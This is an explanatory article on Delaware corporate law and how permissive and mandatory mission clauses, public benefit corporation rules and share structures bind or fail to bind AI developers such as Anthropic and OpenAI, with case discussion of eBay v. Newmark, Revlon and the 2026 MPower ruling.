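# Permissive and mandatory mission clauses in AI companies' governing documents

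## What company documents can permit and what they can require

A mission clause is a term in a company's governing documents that states a public purpose or ranks that purpose against profit. Several AI developers have one, including Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Both have committed in writing to developing AI for the benefit of humanity, and both have taken billions of dollars from investors who expect a return. Some mission clauses only allow directors to give up profit for safety. Others require directors to decide in a certain way, or require the company to do or avoid a particular thing. The difference matters most when a board ignores its mission, because somebody then has to sue, and the law gives very few people the right to do so.

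Delaware law governs the internal affairs of both companies, as it does for most large American corporations.

### Who runs a company, and under which documents

Stockholders own a corporation, but under section 141 of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a board of directors manages the business or directs the people who do, unless the statute or the company's founding document provides otherwise. Stockholders ordinarily elect the directors, and the holders of a majority of the voting shares can usually remove them, with or without cause. If the holders of one class of shares have the right to elect particular directors, only those holders can remove them without cause.

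The founding document is the certificate of incorporation, which a corporation files with the state. Lawyers often call it the charter, but it is different from the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 public statement of principles without the certificate's legal status. The certificate must state a purpose, which can simply be any lawful activity, and it may limit the directors' powers. The Delaware Code also allows a provision of the certificate to depend on outside facts, including a decision by any person or body, as long as the certificate clearly states how those facts affect the provision. A drafter could use this to make the release of an AI model depend on a decision by an outside testing laboratory.

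Bylaws set the rules for meetings, officers and committees, and cannot contradict the certificate. Stockholders can change them without the board, and the board can change them too if the certificate gives it that power. A corporation can also promise its stockholders by contract not to take specified actions, or to take them only with a named person's consent. The Delaware Code makes such a contract enforceable against the company unless it conflicts with the certificate.

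A limited liability company, or LLC, is instead governed mainly by its operating agreement, a contract among its owners and managers that can change almost any of the company's rules. Under the Delaware Code's *Limited Liability Company Act*, the agreement may expand, restrict or abolish the managers' duties. It cannot abolish the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, a contract rule that forbids one party from cheating another out of the bargain they made.

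### To whom directors answer

A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act with loyalty and care for someone else or for a purpose. Directors of a Delaware corporation owe theirs to the corporation and its stockholders, according to *The Delaware Way*, the state's own short guide to its corporate law. Employees, customers and people whom a product might injure are not on the list. (Directors of a charity, such as OpenAI's nonprofit, owe their duties to its charitable purpose.)

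The duty of loyalty forbids directors to put their own interests ahead of the company's or to break the law for profit. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide, and courts find a breach only in cases of gross negligence, meaning a drastic departure from what a careful person in the role would do. A certificate can excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith.

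Courts apply these duties through the business judgment rule, under which they do not second-guess informed, good-faith decisions by directors who have no conflict of interest. Chandler (2010) explains the rule in *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster*. The court first presumes that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that they were serving the company. A plaintiff must rebut this presumption with evidence, for instance that most of the directors who approved the decision had a personal interest in it or had not informed themselves. If the plaintiff fails, the directors win as long as the decision had any rational business purpose, even if it turned out badly. If the plaintiff succeeds, the directors must prove that the decision was entirely fair. Courts apply an intermediate standard, enhanced scrutiny, to takeover defenses,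 and directors must then show that their actions were reasonable.

### The lawsuit that drafters had in mind

The *Harvard Law Review* chapter *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* traces the structures of OpenAI and Anthropic to founders who doubted that the profit motive could control the risks of AI and looked for ways to insulate their boards from stockholders. Stockholders can put legal pressure on directors by suing them for giving up profit. Two Delaware decisions show when such a suit can succeed.

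The first concerned craigslist, the classified-ads website, which charged only for job listings in some cities and apartment listings in New York. In 2004 eBay paid $32 million for 28.4% of the company. Half the money went to a departing stockholder, and the founder Craig Newmark and the chief executive James Buckmaster, who held the remaining shares, received $8 million each. When eBay launched a competing site in 2007, as its contract allowed, the two men responded by using their control of the board to adopt a rights plan (a "poison pill") that made it harder for eBay to sell its shares as a block. They also staggered the board elections, so eBay lost its guaranteed seat, and offered new shares on terms that eBay declined, which diluted its stake to 24.9%.

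Newmark and Buckmaster defended the rights plan as a way to protect craigslist's public-service culture from whoever might buy the company after their deaths. Chandler found that the directors had acted to punish eBay and had used "culture" as a cover. He also held that directors of a for-profit corporation could not use a rights plan to defend a strategy that openly refuses to maximize value for stockholders. He reasoned that they had chosen the corporate form and taken an investor's money: "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that." The court rescinded the rights plan and the share issue but upheld the staggered board.

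The judgment did not require craigslist to charge for more listings. eBay had challenged three measures aimed at its shares in craigslist, and Chandler noted that the two men could keep the site as it was as long as they held the majority. He added that under the business judgment rule the court would not question a rational view that charitable gifts, higher wages or a particular culture eventually benefit stockholders. The directors lost because they admitted to a policy of forgoing value, made no serious attempt to connect it to any return, and had to defend it under enhanced scrutiny.

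The second decision deals with the sale of a company. In 1985 the board of Revlon, the cosmetics maker, fought off a bid of $45 a share from Pantry Pride. The Delaware Supreme Court later approved of these early defenses because the price was too low. Then the bids rose past $50, and the board authorized talks with other buyers. It signed an agreement with a rival bidder, Forstmann Little, that ended the bidding at $57.25 against Pantry Pride's $56.25. One of its reasons was to protect holders of the company's notes, who were threatening to sue. Moore (1986), in *Revlon, Inc. v. MacAndrews & Forbes Holdings, Inc*, wrote for the court that once the break-up of the company had become inevitable, the directors had become "auctioneers" whose task was to get stockholders the best price. Directors may ordinarily consider other groups if stockholders get some rationally related benefit, but they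 may not do so during an auction. The court upheld an injunction against the deal.

*Revlon* remains the law. *The Corporate Guide* (2022, updated June 2026), from the law firm Faegre Drinker, describes a duty to take reasonable steps toward the best available price and notes that this is not a new type of fiduciary duty. The Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis applied the idea to Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in an interview with the Associated Press (Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*). He said that even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong person to police the public square, refusing his offer would have breached their duties because it was so far above their advisers' valuation. This goes further than *Revlon* itself, where the auction duty began only after the board had put the company up for sale. But directors who face a very high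 offer can't use the easiest reason for refusing, that the price is too low.

Unless the company is being sold, directors of an ordinary corporation already have a great deal of freedom, though scholars disagree about its limits. Miller (2023), in *Delaware Law Requires Directors to Manage the Corporation*, complains that eminent law professors have argued for decades that directors may favor other groups even at stockholders' long-term expense, or at least that the law is unclear. In Miller's view, *Revlon* and an earlier takeover case settled the point against them, and the *eBay* opinion supports this reading. The dispute affects few decisions in practice, because a board can nearly always argue that caution benefits stockholders in the long run, since a dangerous product brings lawsuits, regulation and lost customers. For this reason, some of the scholars discussed in *Amoral Drift in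 AI Corporate Governance* regard a special corporate form for public-minded companies as nearly redundant.

### Permissive and mandatory clauses

A permissive clause lets decision-makers forgo profit without being liable to investors. Such a clause might read, "The managers may delay or abandon any product that they believe to be unsafe, and no investor shall have a claim against them for doing so." An LLC could easily put this sentence in its operating agreement. In an ordinary corporation's certificate, the sentence might not hold up, because a certificate cannot excuse disloyalty and an investor could call the sacrifice of stockholders' money disloyal. Delaware offers the public benefit corporation partly to remove that doubt. Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance stockholders' money against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects.

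A clause is mandatory if breaching it is a legal wrong that someone can take to court. The word "shall" does not by itself make a clause mandatory, and if no one entitled to sue wants to, a clause that uses it works in practice like a permission.

Mandatory clauses come in two kinds. A duty about reasons limits what directors may weigh but leaves the decision to them. Such a clause might read, "In deciding whether to release a model, the directors shall consider only the safety of the public and shall give no weight to profit." A duty about conduct requires or forbids a specific act, as in "The company shall not release a model until an independent laboratory has certified that it passed the tests in Schedule A."

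The two duties require very different proof. To show a breach of the duty about reasons, a plaintiff has to prove what the directors were thinking, and directors with good lawyers will have minutes that record the right considerations. Courts can recognize a pretext, as the court did in *eBay*, but that took a nine-day trial and more than a thousand exhibits, and the directors had the burden of justifying the rights plan. To show a breach of the duty about conduct, the plaintiff only has to prove that the laboratory issued no certificate.

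Proof is easier when a duty names specific tests, but someone must choose those tests in advance. A test that made sense when the clause was drafted may be useless two generations of models later, or block a harmless release. A duty about reasons stays relevant because it names no test. Companies also have an obvious reason to prefer it, since it leaves them free to act on their own judgment.

### Four questions and two situations

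Four questions separate a clause that binds from one that only sounds binding:

1. Who must do what under the clause? It may bind the directors, the company or a trustee, and it may govern their reasons or their conduct.
2. Who has standing, that is, the legal right to bring this particular claim?
3. How strictly would a court review the decision, and what could it order? Review ranges from the business judgment rule to entire fairness. The order may be damages, the reversal of a transaction, or an injunction, which stops an act before or while it happens.
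4. Who can change the clause?

A useful baseline for who can sue is section 124 of Delaware's general corporation statute, which allows three kinds of lawsuit when a company exceeds the powers its certificate gives it. A stockholder can ask for an injunction. The company, or stockholders suing on its behalf, can claim damages from the responsible directors and officers. The Attorney General can seek to stop the unauthorized business or dissolve the corporation. The section does not mention customers, employees or the general public.

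A company can amend any part of its certificate, including its purposes, so the certificate is not a "forever" contract, as Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 242* puts it. Under the Delaware Code, the board must first propose the amendment, and a majority of the outstanding voting stock must then approve it. A class of stock gets a separate vote if the change would harm that class's own rights. The certificate can require a larger majority, and removing that requirement takes the same larger majority. Neither the board nor the stockholders can delete a mission clause alone, but together they can remove this restraint on themselves.

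Two hypothetical cases show how much the answers matter. In both, an AI company has finished a model that would earn a lot of money, and its safety staff have reported a serious concern about it.

If a board delays a model's release for 90 days and a competitor takes the customers, an investor may sue the directors over the lost revenue. A permissive clause helps the board, which can cite it in asking the court to dismiss the case. The board would probably have won anyway under the business judgment rule, by explaining that a harmful release would have cost the company more than the delay. The clause makes a difference when directors cannot or will not make that argument, because they believe the delay is right but expect it to leave stockholders poorer.

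If the board puts the model on sale despite the concern, the permissive clause does not help anyone who wants to stop it. The clause allows directors to hold a product back, so they breach no duty by choosing not to. An employee or a member of the public has no standing to sue. A stockholder has standing but no breach to complain of, and the business judgment rule protects a decision to sell just as it protects a decision to wait. If the release broke a safety law, the stockholder might have a claim, since directors may not break the law for profit, but that claim would exist without the mission clause.

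Either of the hypothetical mandatory clauses would change the legal position on the release. If the certificate of incorporation contained the duty about reasons, a stockholder could allege that the directors had weighed profit, but would have to prove it. If it contained the duty about conduct, the stockholder could seek an injunction because the laboratory had not issued its certificate, and the Attorney General might be able to do the same. The worried employee would still have no claim under either clause.

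## Delaware's public benefit corporation law: a duty to balance that few can enforce

A stockholder who objects to an ordinary corporation's dangerous product usually cannot claim that the directors breached a duty. The public benefit corporation (PBC), which Delaware created in 2013, is supposed to make such a claim possible by requiring directors to balance profit against other interests. Anthropic and OpenAI Group PBC, the for-profit company that OpenAI's nonprofit controls, both use this form. The duty is worded as mandatory, since directors "shall" balance these interests, but the surrounding sections make it very hard to breach and allow few people to sue over a breach.

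### The duty and its safe harbor

Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a PBC must identify itself as one in the heading of its certificate of incorporation and name at least one specific public benefit among its purposes. Section 362 defines a public benefit as a positive effect, or a reduction of negative effects, on any category of people, entities, communities or interests other than stockholders in their capacity as stockholders. The section lists artistic and technological effects among its examples and sets no minimum size for the benefit.

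Section 365(a) requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the certificate. The statute does not define "balance", rank the three interests or give any of them a minimum weight, so a board that puts stockholders' financial interests first in nearly every decision may still be complying. (OpenAI's 2025 certificate departs from this open-ended balancing for safety decisions.) At an AI company, the people materially affected could include users, workers whom its models replace and anyone whom a misused model might injure, whether or not the certificate mentions them.

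Under section 365(b), directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct, so such a person cannot enforce the balancing duty on that basis. *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* (Dammann 2024) gives the example of a certificate that names the economic development of a particular city as the company's public benefit. If the company does nothing for the city, the city cannot sue.

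The same subsection contains a safe harbor for directors. A balancing decision satisfies a director's fiduciary duties to the company and its stockholders if the director was informed and disinterested, and if the decision was not one "that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Dammann finds this standard very close to the business judgment rule. In his reading, the legislature replaced that rule's good-faith requirement with a generously worded test of reasonableness.

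Section 365(c) gives directors two further protections. First, owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in a balancing decision, unless it would in an ordinary corporation. A director with a fortune in stock can therefore count as disinterested when voting on a product launch that would raise the share price. Second, if there is no conflict of interest, failing to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty for the purposes of excusing directors from damages or reimbursing their legal costs. The certificate can therefore excuse directors from damages for such failures. This second protection is a default, which a company can remove in its certificate if it wants directors to face damages for ignoring the mission.

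Section 366 also requires the company to send its stockholders a statement at least every two years. The statement must give the company's objectives for the public benefit and the people affected, the standards it uses to measure progress, facts about its progress under those standards, and an assessment of its success. The board chooses the objectives and the standards. The company need not publish the statement or have an outsider check it unless its certificate or bylaws require it to.

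### The price of a lawsuit

Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty. Under section 367, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares on the day they file. If the company is listed on a national exchange, stock with a market value of $2 million is enough when that is less than 2% of the shares.

The two tests require the same stake, $2 million, when a company is worth $100 million. Above that value, listing greatly reduces the stake investors need to sue. Investors in an unlisted PBC worth $10 billion would need a $200 million stake, but only $2 million after the company listed its shares. For a company of Anthropic's size, the difference is billions of dollars.

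Stockholders of an ordinary Delaware corporation need no minimum holding to bring a derivative action, in which they sue on the company's behalf, according to the open casebook H2O. Stockholders of a PBC must also meet the usual conditions for such an action, including having owned stock at the time of the disputed decision. An advocacy group could buy $2 million of stock in a listed AI company in advance, but it could not buy stock after a bad release and then bring a derivative claim over it.

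In *The "Value" of a Public Benefit Corporation*, Fisch and Solomon (2021) doubt that investors who meet the threshold will sue. Large holders of a listed company are mostly institutions with duties to their own investors, and a pension fund has little reason to sue a company for favoring profit over its public benefit. This concern is strongest where the 2% test applies, since a foundation or a wealthy individual could afford the required stake in a listed company.

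The plaintiffs would probably not win damages either. Dammann notes that stockholders often lose no money when directors neglect a public benefit, so they have nothing to recover. Their remaining remedy is a court order requiring the directors to stop or reconsider.

### The first ruling

Delaware had no direct case law on public benefit corporations (PBCs) for thirteen years, according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026). Then, on July 29, 2026, Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook dismissed a lawsuit by investors in MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students.

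Cook (2026) took the facts in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* from the investors' complaint. MPower's loan agreements required it to hold $17 million in cash by the end of January 2025, and its attempts to raise money had failed. Two funds, Tilden Park and King Street, already held nearly $109 million of its debt and about a quarter of its stock. One day before the deadline, they offered $20 million, with an option to convert their debt into stock at $2.04 a share, a price that later rose to $2.25. A 2021 financing round had valued the shares at $15.50. Conversion would give the funds nearly 85% of the company and cut the other stockholders' stake from 74.5% to 15%.

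The board appointed a committee of three independent directors, which hired its own lawyers and financial adviser and invited competing offers. Holders of more than half the stock wrote to object and ask for a stockholder vote. The company's counsel and its chief executive had also favored a vote. The committee approved the deal without a vote, and stockholders with nearly 30% of the shares sued.

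The plaintiffs relied on *Revlon*, which requires directors who sell control of an ordinary corporation to seek the best price. Cook distinguished a standard of conduct, which is what directors must do, from a standard of review, which is how a court tests whether they did it. He held that *Revlon* imposes no standard of conduct on PBC directors, because a duty to pursue price alone would contradict their duty to balance. He left open whether a court should still apply a form of enhanced scrutiny, perhaps by asking whether the directors' balancing fell outside a range of reasonableness. He did not need to decide that question because the plaintiffs could not overcome the safe harbor.

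The plaintiffs conceded that the committee members were disinterested but argued that they should have searched harder for a better deal. Cook replied that this concerned only the stockholders' money. PBC directors must consider three interests, so plaintiffs who claim that directors were uninformed must plead facts about those interests. Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026) reads this as a requirement to address all three, not just price. Cook then equated a decision that no sensible person would approve with corporate waste, for which a company would "literally have to get nothing whatsoever for what it gave", and MPower had received a loan it badly needed.

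The plaintiffs also argued in their brief that the committee had done no balancing. Cook rejected this argument as too late and unsupported, and noted that the plaintiffs could have demanded the company's records before suing. He also said that directors who "utterly failed to attempt to" balance might conceivably be acting in bad faith, but that section 365(c) would still seem to shield them from damages if they had no conflict of interest.

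The balancing duty thus protected the directors from their investors, because the plaintiffs had to plead more when the directors had more to consider. Taken literally, Cook's rule could also defeat a plaintiff with the opposite complaint. If a board studied the price of a deal closely but never asked how the deal would affect the public, a stockholder could prove that the directors were uninformed about two of the interests they had to balance, but not about the third, the stockholders' financial interest. It would be strange to excuse the directors because they had considered the price, and a later court could limit the rule to complaints about price. Cook did not face this question, because the investors in MPower wanted a better deal for themselves. As of his ruling, no Delaware court had decided a claim that a board had sacrificed its public benefit to profit.

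### How "shall" comes to work as "may"

PBC status works like a permissive clause when an AI company's board delays a risky model and an investor sues over the lost revenue. The directors can admit that the delay will probably leave stockholders poorer, whereas a similar admission helped defeat the directors of craigslist.

If the board releases the model despite a warning from its safety staff, a stockholder who meets the threshold can allege a breach of the balancing duty. But suppose the directors read the safety report, discussed it for an hour and decided that the revenue would pay for research that serves the mission. They were informed, their stock does not make them conflicted, and the company received something for its decision, so the safe harbor covers them, as it would have if they had withheld the model.

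A plaintiff would have a better chance if the directors had refused to look at the safety report. The directors' duty to be informed extends to the interests of the people affected, and a board that never asks about those interests has arguably breached it. How serious the failure must be is unsettled. Cook discussed both the usual test, gross negligence, and a stricter one, whether the directors' efforts fell outside a range of reasonableness. The investors in MPower lost under either.

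In practice, the balancing duty affects what directors must consider but has very little control over what they decide. It can make a board read a report and record that it did so, which means directors who don't take the mission seriously can satisfy the law with careful minutes. Directors who do take it seriously gain real freedom from investors.

### Other states' laws

Before Delaware passed its public benefit corporation (PBC) law, many other states had passed constituency statutes, which apply to any corporation. Most are permissive, allowing directors to consider employees, customers and communities, though a few require it. Directors can cite these statutes when an investor objects to a decision, but employees and neighbors generally have no right to sue under them. Delaware has no such statute for ordinary corporations, so a company there that wants the same protection has more reason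 to become a PBC.

A second group of laws follows the Model Benefit Corporation Legislation, which was drafted and promoted to states by B Lab, a nonprofit that certifies companies for their social and environmental performance. Maryland passed the first benefit corporation law in 2010, and by Dammann's count, 42 states and the District of Columbia had some version by the end of 2023. Many of these laws require a company to pursue a general public benefit, which Fisch and Solomon describe as a material positive impact on society and the environment as a whole. A Delaware PBC can name a benefit as narrow as lending to poor students, although its directors must still balance the interests of everyone the company materially affects. Many other states require directors to "consider" other groups' interests rather than balance them.

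Several states have a special lawsuit, the benefit enforcement proceeding, for claims that a company has neglected its purpose. Beneficiaries ordinarily cannot bring one. In Connecticut, for instance, the company itself can, as can stockholders with at least 5% of a class of shares, a higher threshold than Delaware's. According to Fisch and Solomon, these proceedings offer injunctions but not damages. Unlike Delaware's statute, B Lab's model text lets a company name other people in its articles or bylaws who can bring the proceeding. A developer under such a law could give a safety organization the right to sue, but would not be required to.

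### What companies promise, and what they report

A court can enforce a purpose only if it can tell whether the company has pursued it. Fisch and Solomon collected the certificates of 14 Delaware PBCs, the four then publicly traded and the ten largest with venture capital funding, and found most of the purposes too vague to have legal force. The insurer Lemonade promised to "harness technology and social impact to be the world's most loved insurance company". Veeva, a software company, promised to help make the industries it serves more productive and to create high-quality jobs, and quoted its principle of doing the right thing. Vital Farms, which sells eggs, promised among other things to bring joy to its customers.

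MPower's purpose, "Lending to Students of Low-Income Backgrounds," was the only one in the sample that Fisch and Solomon thought could be measured objectively. MPower was also the first PBC whose directors had to defend a decision in a Delaware court, but the investors who sued over its financing made no allegations about its mission.

The sample is small, and Fisch and Solomon do not present it as representative. They chose the companies for their economic importance, which makes the sample useful for thinking about AI developers, which also raise large sums from outside investors. Their examples show why a vague purpose is hard to apply even in good faith. Kickstarter, the crowdfunding company, gives 5% of its profits to arts organizations and groups fighting inequality. It also opposed its employees' effort to unionize and allegedly fired two of them for organizing. Its stated purpose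 does not specify how to weigh the donations against the treatment of employees.

Company reports have not filled the gap. Fisch and Solomon cite an early study that found 8% to 10% compliance with state reporting rules, another that found the required report on the website of only one of 697 Nevada benefit corporations, and later work that found rates mostly below 20%. These figures are of little use for judging compliance in Delaware, where a company can comply by sending a statement only to its stockholders. Outsiders have no right to see those statements, so they cannot easily count them.

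*A Strong First Step* (2026) views reporting more favorably. It argues that companies that take the duty seriously get a regular occasion to review their decisions and improve on them, and that committing to the form can help create a culture around the purpose. This is plausible for a company whose leaders already care about the mission, but less reassuring to anyone worried about their successors.

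### A majority can leave

A PBC can change its named benefit, or become an ordinary corporation again, through the usual procedure for amending a certificate. By default, Dammann notes, this requires only a board resolution and a simple majority of the outstanding voting shares. The original law required 90% of the shares to approve a conversion into a PBC, but the legislature lowered this to two-thirds in 2015 and to a simple majority in 2020. Fisch and Solomon point out that the 2020 amendments also made it easier to leave the form. Elon Musk's xAI gave up its benefit status in 2024, though under Nevada's separate law.

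The board's role is a weak obstacle because stockholders elect the board, and voting control can change quickly. MPower's agreement with the two funds entitled them to appoint seven directors, a majority of the board, and conversion would give them nearly 85% of the stock. They would then have enough votes under the default rule to delete the commitment to low-income students, even if every other stockholder objected.

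Dammann examined the certificates of all 19 PBCs that had traded publicly by the end of 2023, excluding shell companies that had yet to acquire a business. Only four required a supermajority to give up PBC status. Of the remaining 15, 13 had supermajority rules for other parts of the certificate, so their lawyers were familiar with such rules. None of the 19 made it easier for stockholders to sue over the mission. Nine had classes of stock with different voting rights, which typically let founders keep control after selling most of their shares. This can protect the mission, but only while the founders support it.

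Dammann does not take this as proof of bad faith. Most of the law firms that took these companies public had handled only one such transaction, and firms with more experience were more likely to include provisions that strengthened the commitment. He therefore advises legislators to wait while companies experiment. Inexperience with a new legal form is a better explanation for a small company's choices than it would be for those of a large AI developer, which can hire experienced lawyers.

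### What the form is worth

If directors of ordinary corporations already have wide freedom, and PBC directors face review about as lenient, what does the PBC form add? McDonnell (2026), in *Unbecoming Public Benefit Corporations*, argues that it adds too little for the people who need it most: founders who would truly accept lower profits for a mission, and investors, employees and customers who want to join them but fear that the mission is only marketing. Such founders want to be able to say, "if I'm lying, you can sue me", but that promise offers little assurance if the lawsuit will almost certainly fail.

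McDonnell was reviewing a book by Michael Dorff, a law professor who supports the PBC form while agreeing that lawsuits over the mission are very unlikely to succeed. Dorff would first let the number of PBCs grow and tighten enforcement later, since strict rules now might scare companies away. McDonnell would rather scare some away, because a founder who only wants the reputation of a PBC can run a responsible business as an ordinary corporation, and too many such founders could ruin that reputation for other PBCs.

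Dorff, Hicks and Solomon (2021) found in *The Future or Fancy?* that venture capital funds were accepting PBCs as investments that can earn an adequate return, although PBC status itself may have been a secondary factor in their decisions. This supports Dorff's view that the form is practical. It also fits McDonnell's suspicion, since investors have little reason to avoid a duty they do not expect to cost them anything.

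The strongest evidence of a legal difference comes from sales of control. Cook quotes Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, who wrote in 2014 that directors selling an ordinary corporation cannot consider which bidder would treat employees, customers or society best. That rule does not bind PBC directors. *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision on Public Benefit Corporations* (2026), a law firm's summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, states that they "can and must" balance the other interests when they approve a change of control. The board of an AI company that is a PBC could accept a lower bid from a buyer with better safety practices without having to claim that the bid was worth more.

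The protection also extends to the buyer. Sidley notes that the safe harbor treats directors as having met their duties, so an investor who loses out cannot accuse the buyer of helping the directors breach them. Most legal protections for directors do not cover the buyer. A buyer who promises to respect a mission therefore has less reason to fear a suit from stockholders who wanted the highest price.

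A hostile bid is a harder case. Dorff counts the ability to fend off raiders without a *Revlon* duty among the advantages of the form, and Cook's reasoning supports him on the duty to maximize price. But Cook did not rule on a poison pill or any other takeover defense, and he left room for enhanced scrutiny. Dammann describes the likely raider as someone who sees a PBC giving up large profits, buys a controlling stake, converts the company into an ordinary corporation and sells at a gain. The balancing duty lets directors refuse to help, but if a majority of the voting stock wants the money, it can eventually replace them with directors who will cooperate.

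Fisch and Solomon offer the online marketplace Etsy as a warning about this kind of pressure. Etsy went public in 2015 with a B Lab certification and a stated commitment to social good. After some poor results, investors lost patience. The board replaced the chief executive, the company cut 8% of its staff, an activist investor gained a board seat, and Etsy later gave up the certification. Etsy's retreat shows what stockholders can do with powers they also have in a PBC, above all the power to choose the board. It does not show that the balancing duty failed, because Etsy was never a PBC.

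McDonnell thinks it is probably hopeless to define the right balance in advance. Because the duty is weak, he would instead change who makes the decisions, for example by giving employees and other affected groups a part in them. Delaware's PBC statute does not require this, so a company that wants someone other than its investors to choose its directors has to write that arrangement into its own governing documents.

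## Anthropic's certificate of incorporation and prospectus

Anthropic's certificate has contained a mission clause since at least 2021. Willison (2026), a software developer, compared versions that Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, had obtained from the state of Delaware. In the 2021 version, the company's public benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions, up to 2024, end with "the long term benefit of humanity" instead. Anthropic amended the certificate again in September 2026, shortly before it sold shares to the public, and kept the newer wording. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous contributor loops (2026), gives the public benefit as "to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit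 of humanity".

The older phrase resembled the Delaware statute, whose examples of public benefits include cultural and technological effects. The newer one drops technological improvement as a goal in its own right and covers a longer period. This makes the clause harder to test, because directors can defend either withholding a profitable model or releasing it by saying that humanity will be better off in thirty years.

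Neither version mentions safety or ranks the public benefit above profit. "Responsibly" is the only word that limits how the company may work, and the certificate's public benefit clause does not define it. The clause also treats developing advanced AI as part of the benefit, so a board that stopped development altogether could find its decision as hard to justify under the clause as a board that released a model too early. MPower's purpose was lending to students from low-income backgrounds, which a court could at least measure.

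The clause takes effect through Delaware's balancing duty, which requires Anthropic's directors to weigh this benefit against stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company affects. Only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce that duty, and a court would review the directors' choice leniently. A plaintiff could realistically win at most an order to stop or reconsider. The board and the stockholders can change the clause together, and Anthropic's seven co-founders have controlled the stockholders' general vote since the public offering in November 2026.

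### "Legal latitude"

Anthropic has described the clause mainly as a source of freedom for its directors. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the web page that introduced the company's trust, states that Delaware law "expressly permits" the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance profit against other interests. This gives the board "legal latitude" to consider externalities, meaning costs and benefits that fall on people outside a transaction. The page's example is a decision about whether to deploy a particular AI system. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an article on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by lawyers who worked on the structure, likewise explains that this corporate form "allows" the board to pursue stockholders' interests and the mission at the same time.

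The company's 2026 filing for its public offering instead describes Anthropic as "required to balance" the three interests. Both descriptions are accurate, since the statute requires directors to balance the interests but leaves the result to them.

Anthropic also acknowledged that only stockholders can elect, remove and sue directors, and that these powers push directors to put stockholders' financial interests first. Public benefit status allows directors to resist that pressure lawfully, but in Anthropic's words it "does not make the directors of the corporation directly accountable to other stakeholders".

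### What Anthropic told investors

Before an American company sells shares to the public, it must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The main part is the prospectus, which describes the business and the risks of investing in it. Lawyers choose the verbs in a prospectus carefully because investors who lose money can sue for damages over false or misleading statements. These investors don't need the minimum shareholding that Delaware requires for a suit over balancing.

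Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, uses firm verbs for legal duties and voting rights and softer ones for the mission. The company is "required to balance", and the founders' special share "will be entitled" to its votes. By contrast, Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors, "to help ensure" responsible balancing, and the trust "is intended to operate" as an independent body. The closest thing to a general promise about safety is a sentence that Ortutay quotes from the filings: "We strive to help bring humanity safely into an era" of transformative AI.

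An investor would have trouble suing over a failure to strive, because courts generally treat broad statements of aspiration as too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, and Ortutay notes that the words were never legally binding. Anthropic's most measurable public commitments concern money. The company has promised 5% or more of its shares to a fund for public benefit, and the seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Neither pledge restricts what models the company may release.

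The warnings about profit are blunter. Reuters saw the filing before publication, and The Jerusalem Post carried its report as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Anthropic warned that decisions made under its structure "may conflict with" its financial interests, even in the long term, and reduce the value of the shares on sale. The mention of long-term interests is unusual because an ordinary corporation's board would normally claim that caution pays off eventually, as the directors of craigslist failed to do. Anthropic has told buyers that caution might never pay off, so they would find it hard to complain later that the company hid the possibility.

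But "may" doesn't commit the company to sacrificing anything. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks the filing understates both the danger and the company's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. He observes that it mentions existential risk only briefly, and that Anthropic wants to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. On his reading, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators working inside the company, but it will adopt other measures to slow frontier development only if the whole industry does. He also reads the business plan as depending on self-improving AI, and Anthropic as telling investors that it will lose to rivals if it doesn't build it. Directors could cite that statement to justify speed as easily as they could cite the risk warnings to justify delay.

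The filing also leaves open who would decide whether to go ahead with a dangerous release. In *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law, said he had not seen any explicit mandate for management to defer to the board on this. The Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers safety testing, is a separate document that Anthropic writes and revises itself.

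### One share with 50.1% of the votes

Anthropic has five classes of common stock. The public can buy Class A shares, which have one vote each. Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google hold mostly Class N shares, which have the same economic rights but generally no vote. Employees receive Class E shares, which vote only on certain matters. The trust holds the single Class T share and uses it to elect directors.

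The remaining class, Class F, also consists of one share, owned by a limited liability company that belongs to the seven co-founders. The share pays nothing, but it carries 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that issuing more stock cannot dilute this vote. Class A stockholders together have the other 49.9%, however many Class A shares exist. Anthropic warned them that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a stockholder vote.

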